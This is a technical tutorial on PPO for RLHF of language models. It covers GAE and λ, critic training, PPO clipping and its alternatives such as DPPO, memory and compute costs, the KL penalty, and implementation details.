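$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{D-1} R(y) - V(s_t).$$

*VAPO* (2025) points out that for a token 100 steps before the last, the weight on the final reward is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$. The other 99.4% is on the critic's later predictions. At 1,000 steps, the reward's weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

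Early in a long response, GAE at λ = 0.95 compares the current prediction with a weighted average of the predictions that follow. About 95% of the weight falls within the next 60 tokens, or a few sentences. If a mistake lowers the critic's predictions only after those 60 tokens, the drop has almost no effect on the advantage of the token that caused it.

If the critic predicts 0.5 throughout a correct 1,000-token response that earns a reward of 1, every residual is 0 except the last, which is 0.5. At λ = 1, all 1,000 tokens get an advantage of 0.5. At λ = 0.95, the last token still gets 0.5, but a token 100 steps earlier gets 0.003 and the first gets almost nothing, so the policy learns almost entirely from the end of the response.

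*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the default λ of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games. Rewards in those tasks accumulate over many steps, which makes the total noisy and bootstrapping attractive. A single score for a response doesn't accumulate. If it is either 0 or 1, its variance can't exceed 0.25, however long the response is. RLHF work hasn't always used this default. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, set both λ and $\gamma$ to 1.

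Noise still matters for the policy because the gradient for a long response is a sum over many tokens. Larger batches reduce noise but leave bias unchanged, so the best λ depends partly on batch size. Later methods raise λ for longer responses, or use different λ values to train the policy and the critic.

Yuan and colleagues defend separate values of λ by arguing that an arbitrary value function adds no further bias to the policy gradient. But their derivation removes only the baseline, $V(s_t)$. When λ is below 1, the estimate still includes the later predictions, and errors in them can bias the gradient.

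### How the critic learns from the same numbers

The critic needs a target to predict at each prefix. PPO gets one by adding the advantage estimate back to the prediction the critic made before the update:

$$\hat V_t = V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_t) + \hat A_t, \qquad L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t\big)^2\Big].$$

At λ = 1 with an outcome reward and $\gamma = 1$, the old prediction cancels and the target at every token is the final reward. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, use actual returns as targets in this way. At λ = 0, the target is the next prediction plus any immediate reward. For the four-token response, the targets are:

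| Token | Old prediction | Target at λ = 0 | Target at λ = 0.95 | Target at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the update, the same predictions have a mean squared error of about 0.10 at λ = 0 and 0.24 at λ = 1. Comparing losses from runs with different values of λ is therefore a poor way to tell which critic is better.

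Training holds the critic's targets fixed during the update. Otherwise, the critic could reduce the error between neighboring predictions by moving the later one toward the earlier one, which would carry information away from the reward. Even with fixed targets, when λ is below 1 the critic learns partly from predictions it made before the update. Yuan and colleagues warn that such training tends to be unstable, whereas λ = 1 gives an ordinary regression on observed rewards.

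Low values of λ can also make the critic slow to learn from a reward at the end. If a critic stores a separate number for each prefix, all starting at 0, then at λ = 0 the first successful response changes only the prediction before the last token. A second pass over the response changes the prediction before that, so in a 1,000-token response the first prediction doesn't change until the 1,000th pass. A neural network needn't be this slow, because it shares what it learns across prefixes, but its targets for early tokens still contain little beyond its own predictions.

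Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference in performance. Those robots received rewards throughout each episode, so even a target that covered only the next few steps included some real reward. In a long response with one score at the end, most such targets include no real reward.

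## How does PPO keep each policy update small?

An advantage is estimated for the policy that generated the batch, so it becomes a little less accurate with every update. It determines whether PPO should raise or lower a token's probability, but not how far. PPO therefore uses clipping to discourage large changes in that probability.

### Why reusing a batch is tempting and unsafe

Taking several gradient steps on each batch of responses spreads the compute used to generate it over more updates. But the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses, and after the first step, the batch comes from an older policy.

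Importance sampling corrects part of this mismatch by weighting each token by the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy, which generated the batch. If the current policy is twice as likely to write a token as the old policy was, each occurrence counts twice. Training then maximizes $\mathbb{E}_t[\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t]$, an average over the tokens in the batch. This is a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the expected reward. Before the first step every ratio is 1, and the surrogate has the same gradient as the ordinary policy gradient.

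*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that as the two policies move apart, the weights become extreme and the variance of the estimate grows without bound. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5 has a weight of 50, so one lucky sample can dominate a batch.

The ratio also corrects only for the current token. The prefixes in the batch and the continuations used to estimate each advantage still come from the old policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response. If 1,000 tokens each had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. PPO leaves this correction out, so its surrogate objective is accurate only when the new policy is close to the old one.

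For example, suppose a policy begins 90% of its answers with a short method that succeeds 50% of the time and 10% with a long method that succeeds 70% of the time. Its overall success rate is 52%. An update makes the policy choose the long method 90% of the time. Because both methods depend on the same weights, the update also lowers the long method's success rate to 40% and raises the short method's to 55%. The surrogate calculates the gain from switching methods using the old success rates, which adds 16 points. It then multiplies each method's change in success rate by how often the old policy used that method, which adds another 1.5 points. The surrogate therefore predicts a success rate of 69.5%, but the true rate is now 41.5%.

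The surrogate does not penalize such an update. On a fixed batch, its value keeps rising as the probabilities of tokens with positive advantages approach 1 and those of tokens with negative advantages approach 0, no matter how noisy the advantage estimates are.

### TRPO's constraint

TRPO limits the change in the policy's probabilities instead of the change in its weights. According to OpenAI's tutorial on TRPO, policies with very similar weights can perform very differently, so limiting the change in weights does little to prevent a large change in performance.

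In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward:

$$J(\theta) \ge J_{\text{pred}}(\theta) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4 A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J_{\text{pred}}$ is the reward that the surrogate predicts, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the advantage. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the current reward, so any update that raises the right-hand side must improve the policy.

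With advantages of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600, which allows only tiny steps. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, $C$ is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that works without discounting, but its penalty grows roughly with the square of the response length. The bound measures policy change by total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. To keep the penalty below 0.01 for 1,000-token responses with rewards of at most 1, the total variation would have to stay below about 0.00007 after every prefix.

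TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint whose size $\delta$ the developer chooses:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\big] \le \delta.$$

TRPO averages the divergence over the states in the batch because enforcing a limit at every possible state would be impractical. According to the PPO paper, TRPO uses a constraint instead of a penalty because a single penalty coefficient rarely suits different problems, or even the whole of one training run.

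### The clipped objective

PPO moves the limit into the objective itself:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping's effect on a token depends on the token's ratio and the sign of its advantage.

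| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

When the ratio is inside the range, the two terms are equal and the token contributes as it would to the plain surrogate. When the ratio is outside the range, the terms differ and the objective uses the smaller one. With an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, the terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The smaller term, 1.2, doesn't change if the ratio rises or falls slightly, so the gradient is zero. With the same advantage and a ratio of 0.5, the terms are 0.5 and 0.8. The smaller term, 0.5, still depends on the ratio, so the gradient raises the token's probability back toward the range.

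When the advantage is negative, clipping works in the opposite direction. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.5, the unclipped term is −0.5 and the clipped term is −0.8. The minimum is the constant −0.8, which has no gradient, so PPO stops lowering the probability of a token it has already made much less likely. At a ratio of 1.5, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

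A token's probability can move in the opposite direction to its advantage because all tokens share the model's weights, so an update that raises one token's probability can lower another's. Without the minimum in PPO's objective, clipping would also remove the gradient that corrects such a move.

The gradient for a single token is

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = m_t\, \rho_t\, \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

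where the mask $m_t$ is 0 in the two cells of the table with no gradient and 1 elsewhere. The ratio therefore has two uses. As a weight, it corrects for the age of the data, and through the mask it decides when to stop.

### Why clipping doesn't enforce a limit

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further out of range, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside the range. A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.19 still gets its full gradient, and one large step might take the ratio to 1.5. Clipping then sets that token's gradient to zero, which doesn't pull the ratio back. Later steps can push it even higher, because the gradients of similar tokens change the same weights and because optimizers such as Adam carry momentum from earlier steps. PPO also doesn't check the ratios after the last step on a batch.

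*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) likewise notes that the weights that maximize the full PPO objective can still violate TRPO's constraint. It attributes PPO's success partly to other stabilizing techniques and to the general robustness of gradient ascent.

Clipping has no effect on the first step on each batch, when every ratio is 1. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* that clipping therefore never has an effect if training takes only one step per batch. Only the learning rate and any other penalties then limit the change in the policy.

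### The full objective and the training loop

The 2017 paper combines the clipped objective with two other terms:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1 \big(V_\theta(s_t) - \hat V_t\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big].$$

The second term is the critic's squared error. The third term, $S$, rewards variety and is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weights of these two terms. The terms need to be combined in a single formula only when the actor and the critic share layers, because the critic's error has no effect on the policy's gradient if they are separate networks.

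Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy becomes the old policy and generates a batch of responses. The software records the probability of each token and the critic's predictions.
2. The software computes the rewards, the advantages and the critic's targets, and holds them fixed.
3. It splits the batch into minibatches. For each one, it recomputes the token probabilities, forms the ratios, and updates the actor and the critic. It may go through the whole batch several times.
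4. It discards the batch and returns to the first step.

Splitting a batch of 1,024 responses into minibatches of 256 gives four updates per pass. By the fourth update, the policy has changed three times, so clipping can take effect even if the software uses each response only once.

Some implementations clip the critic too. Shen and colleagues describe a version that computes the squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with that prediction limited to a range around the old one, and uses the larger error. Suppose the old prediction was 0.5, the new one can differ from it by at most 0.2 before it is clipped, and the target is 1. If the new prediction is 0.8, its squared error is 0.04. The clipped prediction is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09. This larger error is constant, so the gradient is zero. If the target were 0.6 instead, the unclipped error of 0.04 would be the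 larger one, and the gradient would still move the prediction back toward the target. The limit is an absolute change in the predicted reward, so a sensible value depends on the reward's scale.

### The 2017 comparison

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with two kinds of KL penalty on seven simulated robot tasks. Both penalties discourage distance from the old policy, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF discourages distance from the reference policy. One had a fixed coefficient, and the other had an adaptive coefficient, which the algorithm halved after each policy update if the divergence was well below a target and doubled if it was well above.

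Each setting ran with three random seeds per task, for one million time steps per run. Each setting's score is the average over its 21 runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
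| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |

Scores differed most between having a limit and having none, although the negative average without a limit was due to one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker, because clipping's lead over the best adaptive penalty is 0.08, less than the difference between its own results at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3. The tests also used tiny policies, with two hidden layers of 64 units, that produced continuous movements instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary.

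### What changes with a large vocabulary

PPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the limits scale with the old probability. At ε = 0.2, PPO stops encouraging a token that starts at a probability of 0.001 once it reaches 0.0012. It stops discouraging a token that starts at 0.9 once it falls to 0.72. The upper limit has no effect on a token that starts above about 0.83, because the limit would be a probability greater than 1.

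A rare but useful token therefore gains probability slowly. If its probability rose by exactly 20% with each batch, it would take 35 batches to get from 0.001 to 0.5, and the policy would first have to sample it. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wider range isn't a good remedy. For a token to rise from 0.08 to 0.48, ε would have to be 5, and the upper limit would then no longer constrain common tokens. *BandPO* instead computes a separate range for each token from a limit on the divergence of the whole distribution.

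Qi, Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to PPO judging each change by the one token it sampled. The total variation between the old and new policies is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy, and one sample is a poor estimate of that average. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, though very little probability has moved. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is within the clipping range, though 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens.

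During a 4-billion-parameter model's training on mathematics, the tokens affected by clipping included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which often mark a step in the reasoning. Many of the affected tokens were very common words, however, so the list alone doesn't show that clipping blocked useful learning. A separate experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model provides stronger evidence, because removing the limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training substantially more efficient.

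The two groups disagree about which limit is harmful. Li and colleagues blame the upper limit because it restricts how much the policy can raise the probability of rare tokens in good responses. But Qi and colleagues found that removing only the upper limit for rare tokens didn't speed up learning much. Removing only the lower limit gave faster progress at first, followed by a decline as the policy lost variety. They got the best results by removing both limits.

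### Limiting the change in probability

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's one-sided rule but changes the test. It removes a token's gradient if the update would move the ratio further from 1 and the policy's next-token distribution has already changed by more than a threshold $\delta$. Computing the full change would require storing the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The simplest version uses only the sampled token:

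$$\big|\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big| > \delta.$$

This is the same as clipping with $\epsilon$ replaced by $\delta / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$. Most of the larger experiments with this version used a threshold of 0.2. The table compares the resulting ranges with PPO's.

| Old probability | PPO with ε = 0.2 | DPPO with δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0 to 0.201 |
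| 0.08 | 0.064 to 0.096 | 0 to 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

At these settings, DPPO is never stricter than PPO. It allows a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, the example Qi and colleagues use to show that PPO is too lenient. Gains at this threshold are therefore more likely to come from allowing larger updates to rare tokens than from limiting updates to common ones. Both the threshold of 0.15 that Qi and colleagues used in their stability tests and the version of DPPO that measures KL divergence would block that fall.

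In five larger experiments on mathematics, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than GRPO, which uses PPO's clipped objective without a critic. DPPO also raised a learned reward faster in two RLHF experiments. In one of them, later checkpoints had a higher reward but did worse on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares responses to general instructions.

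There is less evidence for DPPO with a critic, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With λ = 1, the training reward collapsed under PPO's clipping but remained stable under DPPO. With λ = 0.99, DPPO also became unstable, so DPPO does not protect the policy from errors in the critic's predictions.

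DPPO still treats every position in a response alike. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this uniform threshold.

### When there is no single old policy

So far, the old policy has been one fixed set of weights. In asynchronous training, the system trains on each rollout as soon as it finishes instead of waiting for a whole batch. An agent's rollout may take so long that the weights change several times before it ends, so different parts of it come from different policies. Hou and colleagues note that recomputing the exact old probabilities would mean storing many past versions of the model. They instead use the probabilities that the generating software recorded as it sampled each token.

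Asynchronous training also changes how a ratio can end up outside the clipping range. In ordinary PPO, every ratio starts at 1, so only updates on the current batch can move it out of range, and a gradient that pulls it back is useful. In asynchronous training, a ratio may be far from 1 before the first update. If a token has a ratio of 10 and a negative advantage, PPO leaves its gradient active and gives it ten times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

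Hou and colleagues therefore mask any token whose ratio falls above or below a set range. Masked tokens get no gradient, whatever the sign of their advantage, while tokens inside the range keep their ratio as a weight. The drawback is that a masked token can no longer return to the range through its own gradient. The ranges are wide, 0.7 to 6 for mathematics with tools and 0.2 to 4 for coding, so the mask removes only large mismatches.

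In the paper's tests, GRPO with ordinary clipping collapsed after about 160 steps, while GRPO with the new method trained stably. But the new method changed both the mask and the source of the old probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how much the two-sided mask contributed.

Where the old probabilities come from can by itself affect whether training is stable. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences give the same token slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. Qi and colleagues found that DPPO was stable when they measured change from the probabilities recorded during generation. When they instead used probabilities recomputed by the training program, the mismatch between the programs grew and performance collapsed.

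### Does language model training need clipping?

Language model training can still need a further limit on updates, even though its learning rates are very low, often around one millionth. Zhang and colleagues tested the two uses of the ratio separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch. Training became unstable when they removed the mask but kept the ratio as a weight, while removing the weight and keeping the mask made little difference.

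The result depends on the algorithm. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates.

They also ran GRPO with one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. The model improved at first, then collapsed within 800 steps. Training stayed stable with their alternative, which skips any response whose average token probability under the current policy is above about 0.86. This rule doesn't compare the current policy with the old one, so the collapse may have come less from moving too far from the old policy than from continuing to train on responses the model was already very likely to write.

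Qi and colleagues identified more precisely which updates make training unstable. They took an unstable method that had no mask and added one that blocked updates only on tokens in poorly rewarded responses, and only when the token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. The harmful updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. PPO's usual range would block them too, along with many smaller changes that may be harmless.

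The best evidence against clipping supports a different kind of limit. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a quadratic penalty:

$$L_t = \rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

With an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope with respect to the ratio is 1 at the start, 0.5 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0 at 1.2. At 1.4 the slope is −1, so the penalty pushes the ratio back toward 1.2, whereas PPO's slope there would be 0.

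The experiments trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and varied the number of passes over each batch. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations, while the penalty kept training stable for longer. The two methods reached similar accuracy, so the penalty's main advantage is that it allows more passes over each batch.

The difference was clearer in RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter model, where the comparison method was RLOO, which also has no critic. On AlpacaEval, the win rate adjusted for response length was 11.3% with the penalty and 7.3% with clipping, but the unadjusted rate was slightly lower with the penalty, at 17.1% against 18.2%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the model scored 59.6 before reinforcement learning, 55.6 after training with the penalty and 47.0 after training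 with clipping.

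## What happens in one RLHF training step with PPO?

RLHF repeats the same training step on each new batch of responses. Stiennon and colleagues trained their smaller summarization model on about 1,950 batches of 512 summaries, and InstructGPT was trained on about 500 batches of the same size.

### The four models and their memory

Standard RLHF needs four language models, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes. The policy and the reference policy both start as copies of the supervised fine-tuned model, and the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. Training updates only the policy and the critic.

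Training therefore changes only the policy and the critic, and these two use most of the memory. *HybridFlow* (2024) explains that a frozen model needs only its parameters, while a model in training also needs gradients and the optimizer's records. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one, using the Adam optimizer and 16-bit weights. The 16 bytes usually consist of 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the totals are as follows.

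| Model | In training? | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | Yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reward model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference policy | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

That total is more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold, and it leaves out the intermediate results that a training update must store and the working memory for generating text. Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives a total of 56 GB for four models of this size, but that figure covers only the weights.

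Measurements in *Unlocking the Critic* support the 16-byte figure. Freezing the critic of a 4-billion-parameter model should save 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 GB on each of eight GPUs. The actual saving was 9.4 GB per GPU, and the extra 2.4 GB came from the critic's intermediate results.

*Efficient RLHF* reduces memory use with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices, so only a small number of parameters need gradients and optimizer records. By default, NVIDIA's library keeps the critic in CPU memory and moves it to the GPUs only when the critic makes predictions or trains. Giving the policy and the critic separate GPUs lets them train at the same time, but in an example in *HybridFlow*, those GPUs are idle for a third of the time.

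Some current runs need fewer models. A program that checks mathematical answers can replace the reward model, and a run without a KL penalty doesn't need a reference policy. NVIDIA's example configuration sets the penalty's coefficient to zero.

### One batch, from prompts to update

*ReaL* (2024) divides a training step into six calls to the models. First, the policy generates responses. The reward model, the reference policy and the critic then each process them, and the last two calls train the policy and the critic. The pseudocode below adds the calculations between these calls.

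```
for each batch:
    prompts   = sample from the dataset
    responses = policy writes an answer to each prompt

    score    = reward_model(prompts, responses)     # one per response
    logp_old = policy log-probability of each token
    logp_ref = reference log-probability of each token
    v_old    = critic(prompts, responses)           # one per token

    reward = -beta * (logp_old - logp_ref)          # every token
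    reward[last token] += score
    advantage = GAE(reward, v_old)
    target    = advantage + v_old
    advantage = normalize(advantage)

    repeat for K passes:
        for each minibatch:
            ratio = exp(policy log-probability now - logp_old)
            update policy with the clipped objective
            update critic toward target
```

Generation is slow because each token takes a separate pass through the policy, while the other models can process the whole response in a single pass.

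The log-probabilities from this stage stay fixed while the batch is in use. Lambert warns of a bug in which the program also uses them as the current policy's log-probabilities. Every ratio then stays near 1, so clipping never takes effect, but training still appears to run normally.

Responses differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones to fit them into one rectangular array. A mask has to exclude the padding and the prompt from the losses. Lambert lists a related bug in which the program adds the reward model's score at the last position of the array instead of at the last token the policy wrote, so the score for a short response lands on padding.

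The critic's targets have to come from the advantages before normalization, because the critic has to predict reward on its original scale. Normalizing then gives the advantages a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch, which keeps the size of the updates steady.

If the policy and the critic are separate models, the order in which they train doesn't affect the result once the program has fixed the advantages and the targets. NVIDIA's library finishes all the critic's updates before starting the policy's, which avoids moving the two models between CPU and GPU memory after every pass.

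The critic accounts for about 40% of the computation after generation, assuming four models of equal size and one pass over the batch. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and a training update takes about 6. The four forward passes and two updates therefore take about 20 operations per parameter per token, and the critic's forward pass and update make up 8 of them.

*Unlocking the Critic* reports timings for the 4-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs. A step took 582 seconds. Generation took 181 seconds, the policy update 160, the critic update 151 and the critic's predictions 38. The run scored answers against known labels, so these figures don't include time for running a reward model.

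### How the reward reaches each token

The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals the KL divergence between the two policies. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, each doubling of a response's probability relative to the reference policy lowers its reward by 0.035 points.

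Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the penalty divides exactly among them. The score arrives only at the last token, $T$:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a response has four tokens, the reward model scores it at 2, and $\beta$ is 0.05.

| Token | Policy's probability | Reference policy's probability | KL part of the reward | Score | Reward |
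|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.069 | 0 | −0.069 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.055 | 2 | 1.945 |

The rewards add up to 1.91. Token 3 gets a small bonus because its probability was lower under the policy than under the reference policy. The penalty can be negative for a single token like this, but its average over the policy's next-token distribution is never negative.

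Because the KL penalty is applied at every token and the score only at the last, GAE treats them differently. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that predicts the same reward at every prefix, the first token of a 1,000-token response receives almost none of the final score, but all of its own KL penalty and most of the penalties for the next few tokens. Training would then push the early tokens back toward the reference policy almost regardless of whether the answer was good.

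Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's responses close to those the reward model saw in training and to encourage variety. Findings differ on how much the penalty matters. Zheng and colleagues found that a token-level penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 was critical for stable training. They contrast this with Anthropic's earlier work, which used a coefficient of 0.001 and found no significant effect. InstructGPT's developers got poor human ratings with a coefficient of either 0 or 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. A coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so the best value for one system may not suit another.

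The policy can still drift far from the reference model if the reward rises enough to offset the KL penalty. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the summarization work with open models. In two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. At $\beta$ = 0.05, the penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points, yet the total reward was still higher than in the other runs. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

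### The critic in the early systems

In the 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because the critic's updates could otherwise partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities, especially early in training, when the critic's errors are large.

In a test that trained one policy with separate actor and critic networks and another with a shared network, the separate networks earned clearly higher rewards but used more memory. The test measured the reward model's score, not people's preferences. It may also have changed two things at once, because only a separate critic can start from the reward model.

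Starting the critic from the reward model makes sense because the reward model already takes the same kind of text as input and outputs a number on the right scale. But it was trained only on finished responses, so its outputs for partial ones can mislead the critic. Zheng and colleagues found that starting the critic from the supervised model gave similar results in the end, and that training the critic for a while before the policy made the early stage more stable. *T1* also trains its critic in advance.

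Stiennon and colleagues also made the critic the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and critic for every version of InstructGPT, so the critic was more than four times the size of the smallest policy and about 3% of the size of the largest.

They gave several reasons for using a 6-billion-parameter critic. Reward models with 175 billion parameters sometimes reached a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for a critic. Models of that size would also have greatly increased the computing resources PPO needed. At an estimated 16 bytes per parameter, a 175-billion-parameter critic would need 2,800 GB, while the 6-billion-parameter one needs 96 GB. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies. Using the same critic throughout also made it easier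 to compare policies of different sizes.

Later work gives some support for using a critic smaller than the policy. *HiPER* (2026), a paper on training agents, argues that predicting a single number is much simpler than generating text. It tested several critic sizes on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and performance stayed competitive with a moderately smaller critic. *SPPO* (2026) pairs a 1.5-billion-parameter critic with a 7-billion-parameter policy, which by the same estimate cuts the critic's memory from 112 GB to 24 GB. But that critic only has to judge how hard a prompt is, which is easier than following the progress of a response.

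The two OpenAI systems had similar PPO settings, although InstructGPT used each batch less.

| | Summarization (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size, in billions of parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 | 1.3, 6 and 175 |
| Critic size | Same as the policy | 6 billion |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Responses per batch | 512 (256 for the larger policy) | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 |
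| Total responses | 1 million | 256,000 |

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight minibatches of 64, making about 4,000 updates over the whole run. They used a clipping range of 0.2 and no discounting. Minibatches of 32 worked slightly better in tests on the smallest model, but the team chose 64 because it made better use of the GPUs.

NVIDIA's example configuration also has 512 responses per batch, but they come from 32 prompts, with 16 responses to each. It allows responses of up to 14,336 tokens, whereas the 2020 summaries had at most 48.

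### Details that change the result

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that they had to get right to reproduce the summarization results. They ran a controlled comparison for reward whitening, the last detail listed below. The argument for the other details below is based mainly on how the algorithm works.

Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, keeps the policy's probabilities consistent between passes. With dropout active, the same policy can give a token a probability of 0.50 on one pass and 0.39 on the next. The ratio would then be 0.78, outside the usual clipping range, before any update has taken place. The same noise would also affect the KL penalty.

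Supervised fine-tuning before PPO should use a separate padding token. Many programs pad with the end-of-sequence token instead, so the mask that hides padding also hides the real end of each response. The model then never learns to stop, and PPO starts from a policy that keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

PPO uses the reward model's score at the end-of-sequence token. The reward model produces a number at every position, but its training used only the number at the end. In one example, it gave 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token and −1.83 two tokens earlier. A program that reads the wrong position would give PPO a reward with little meaning.

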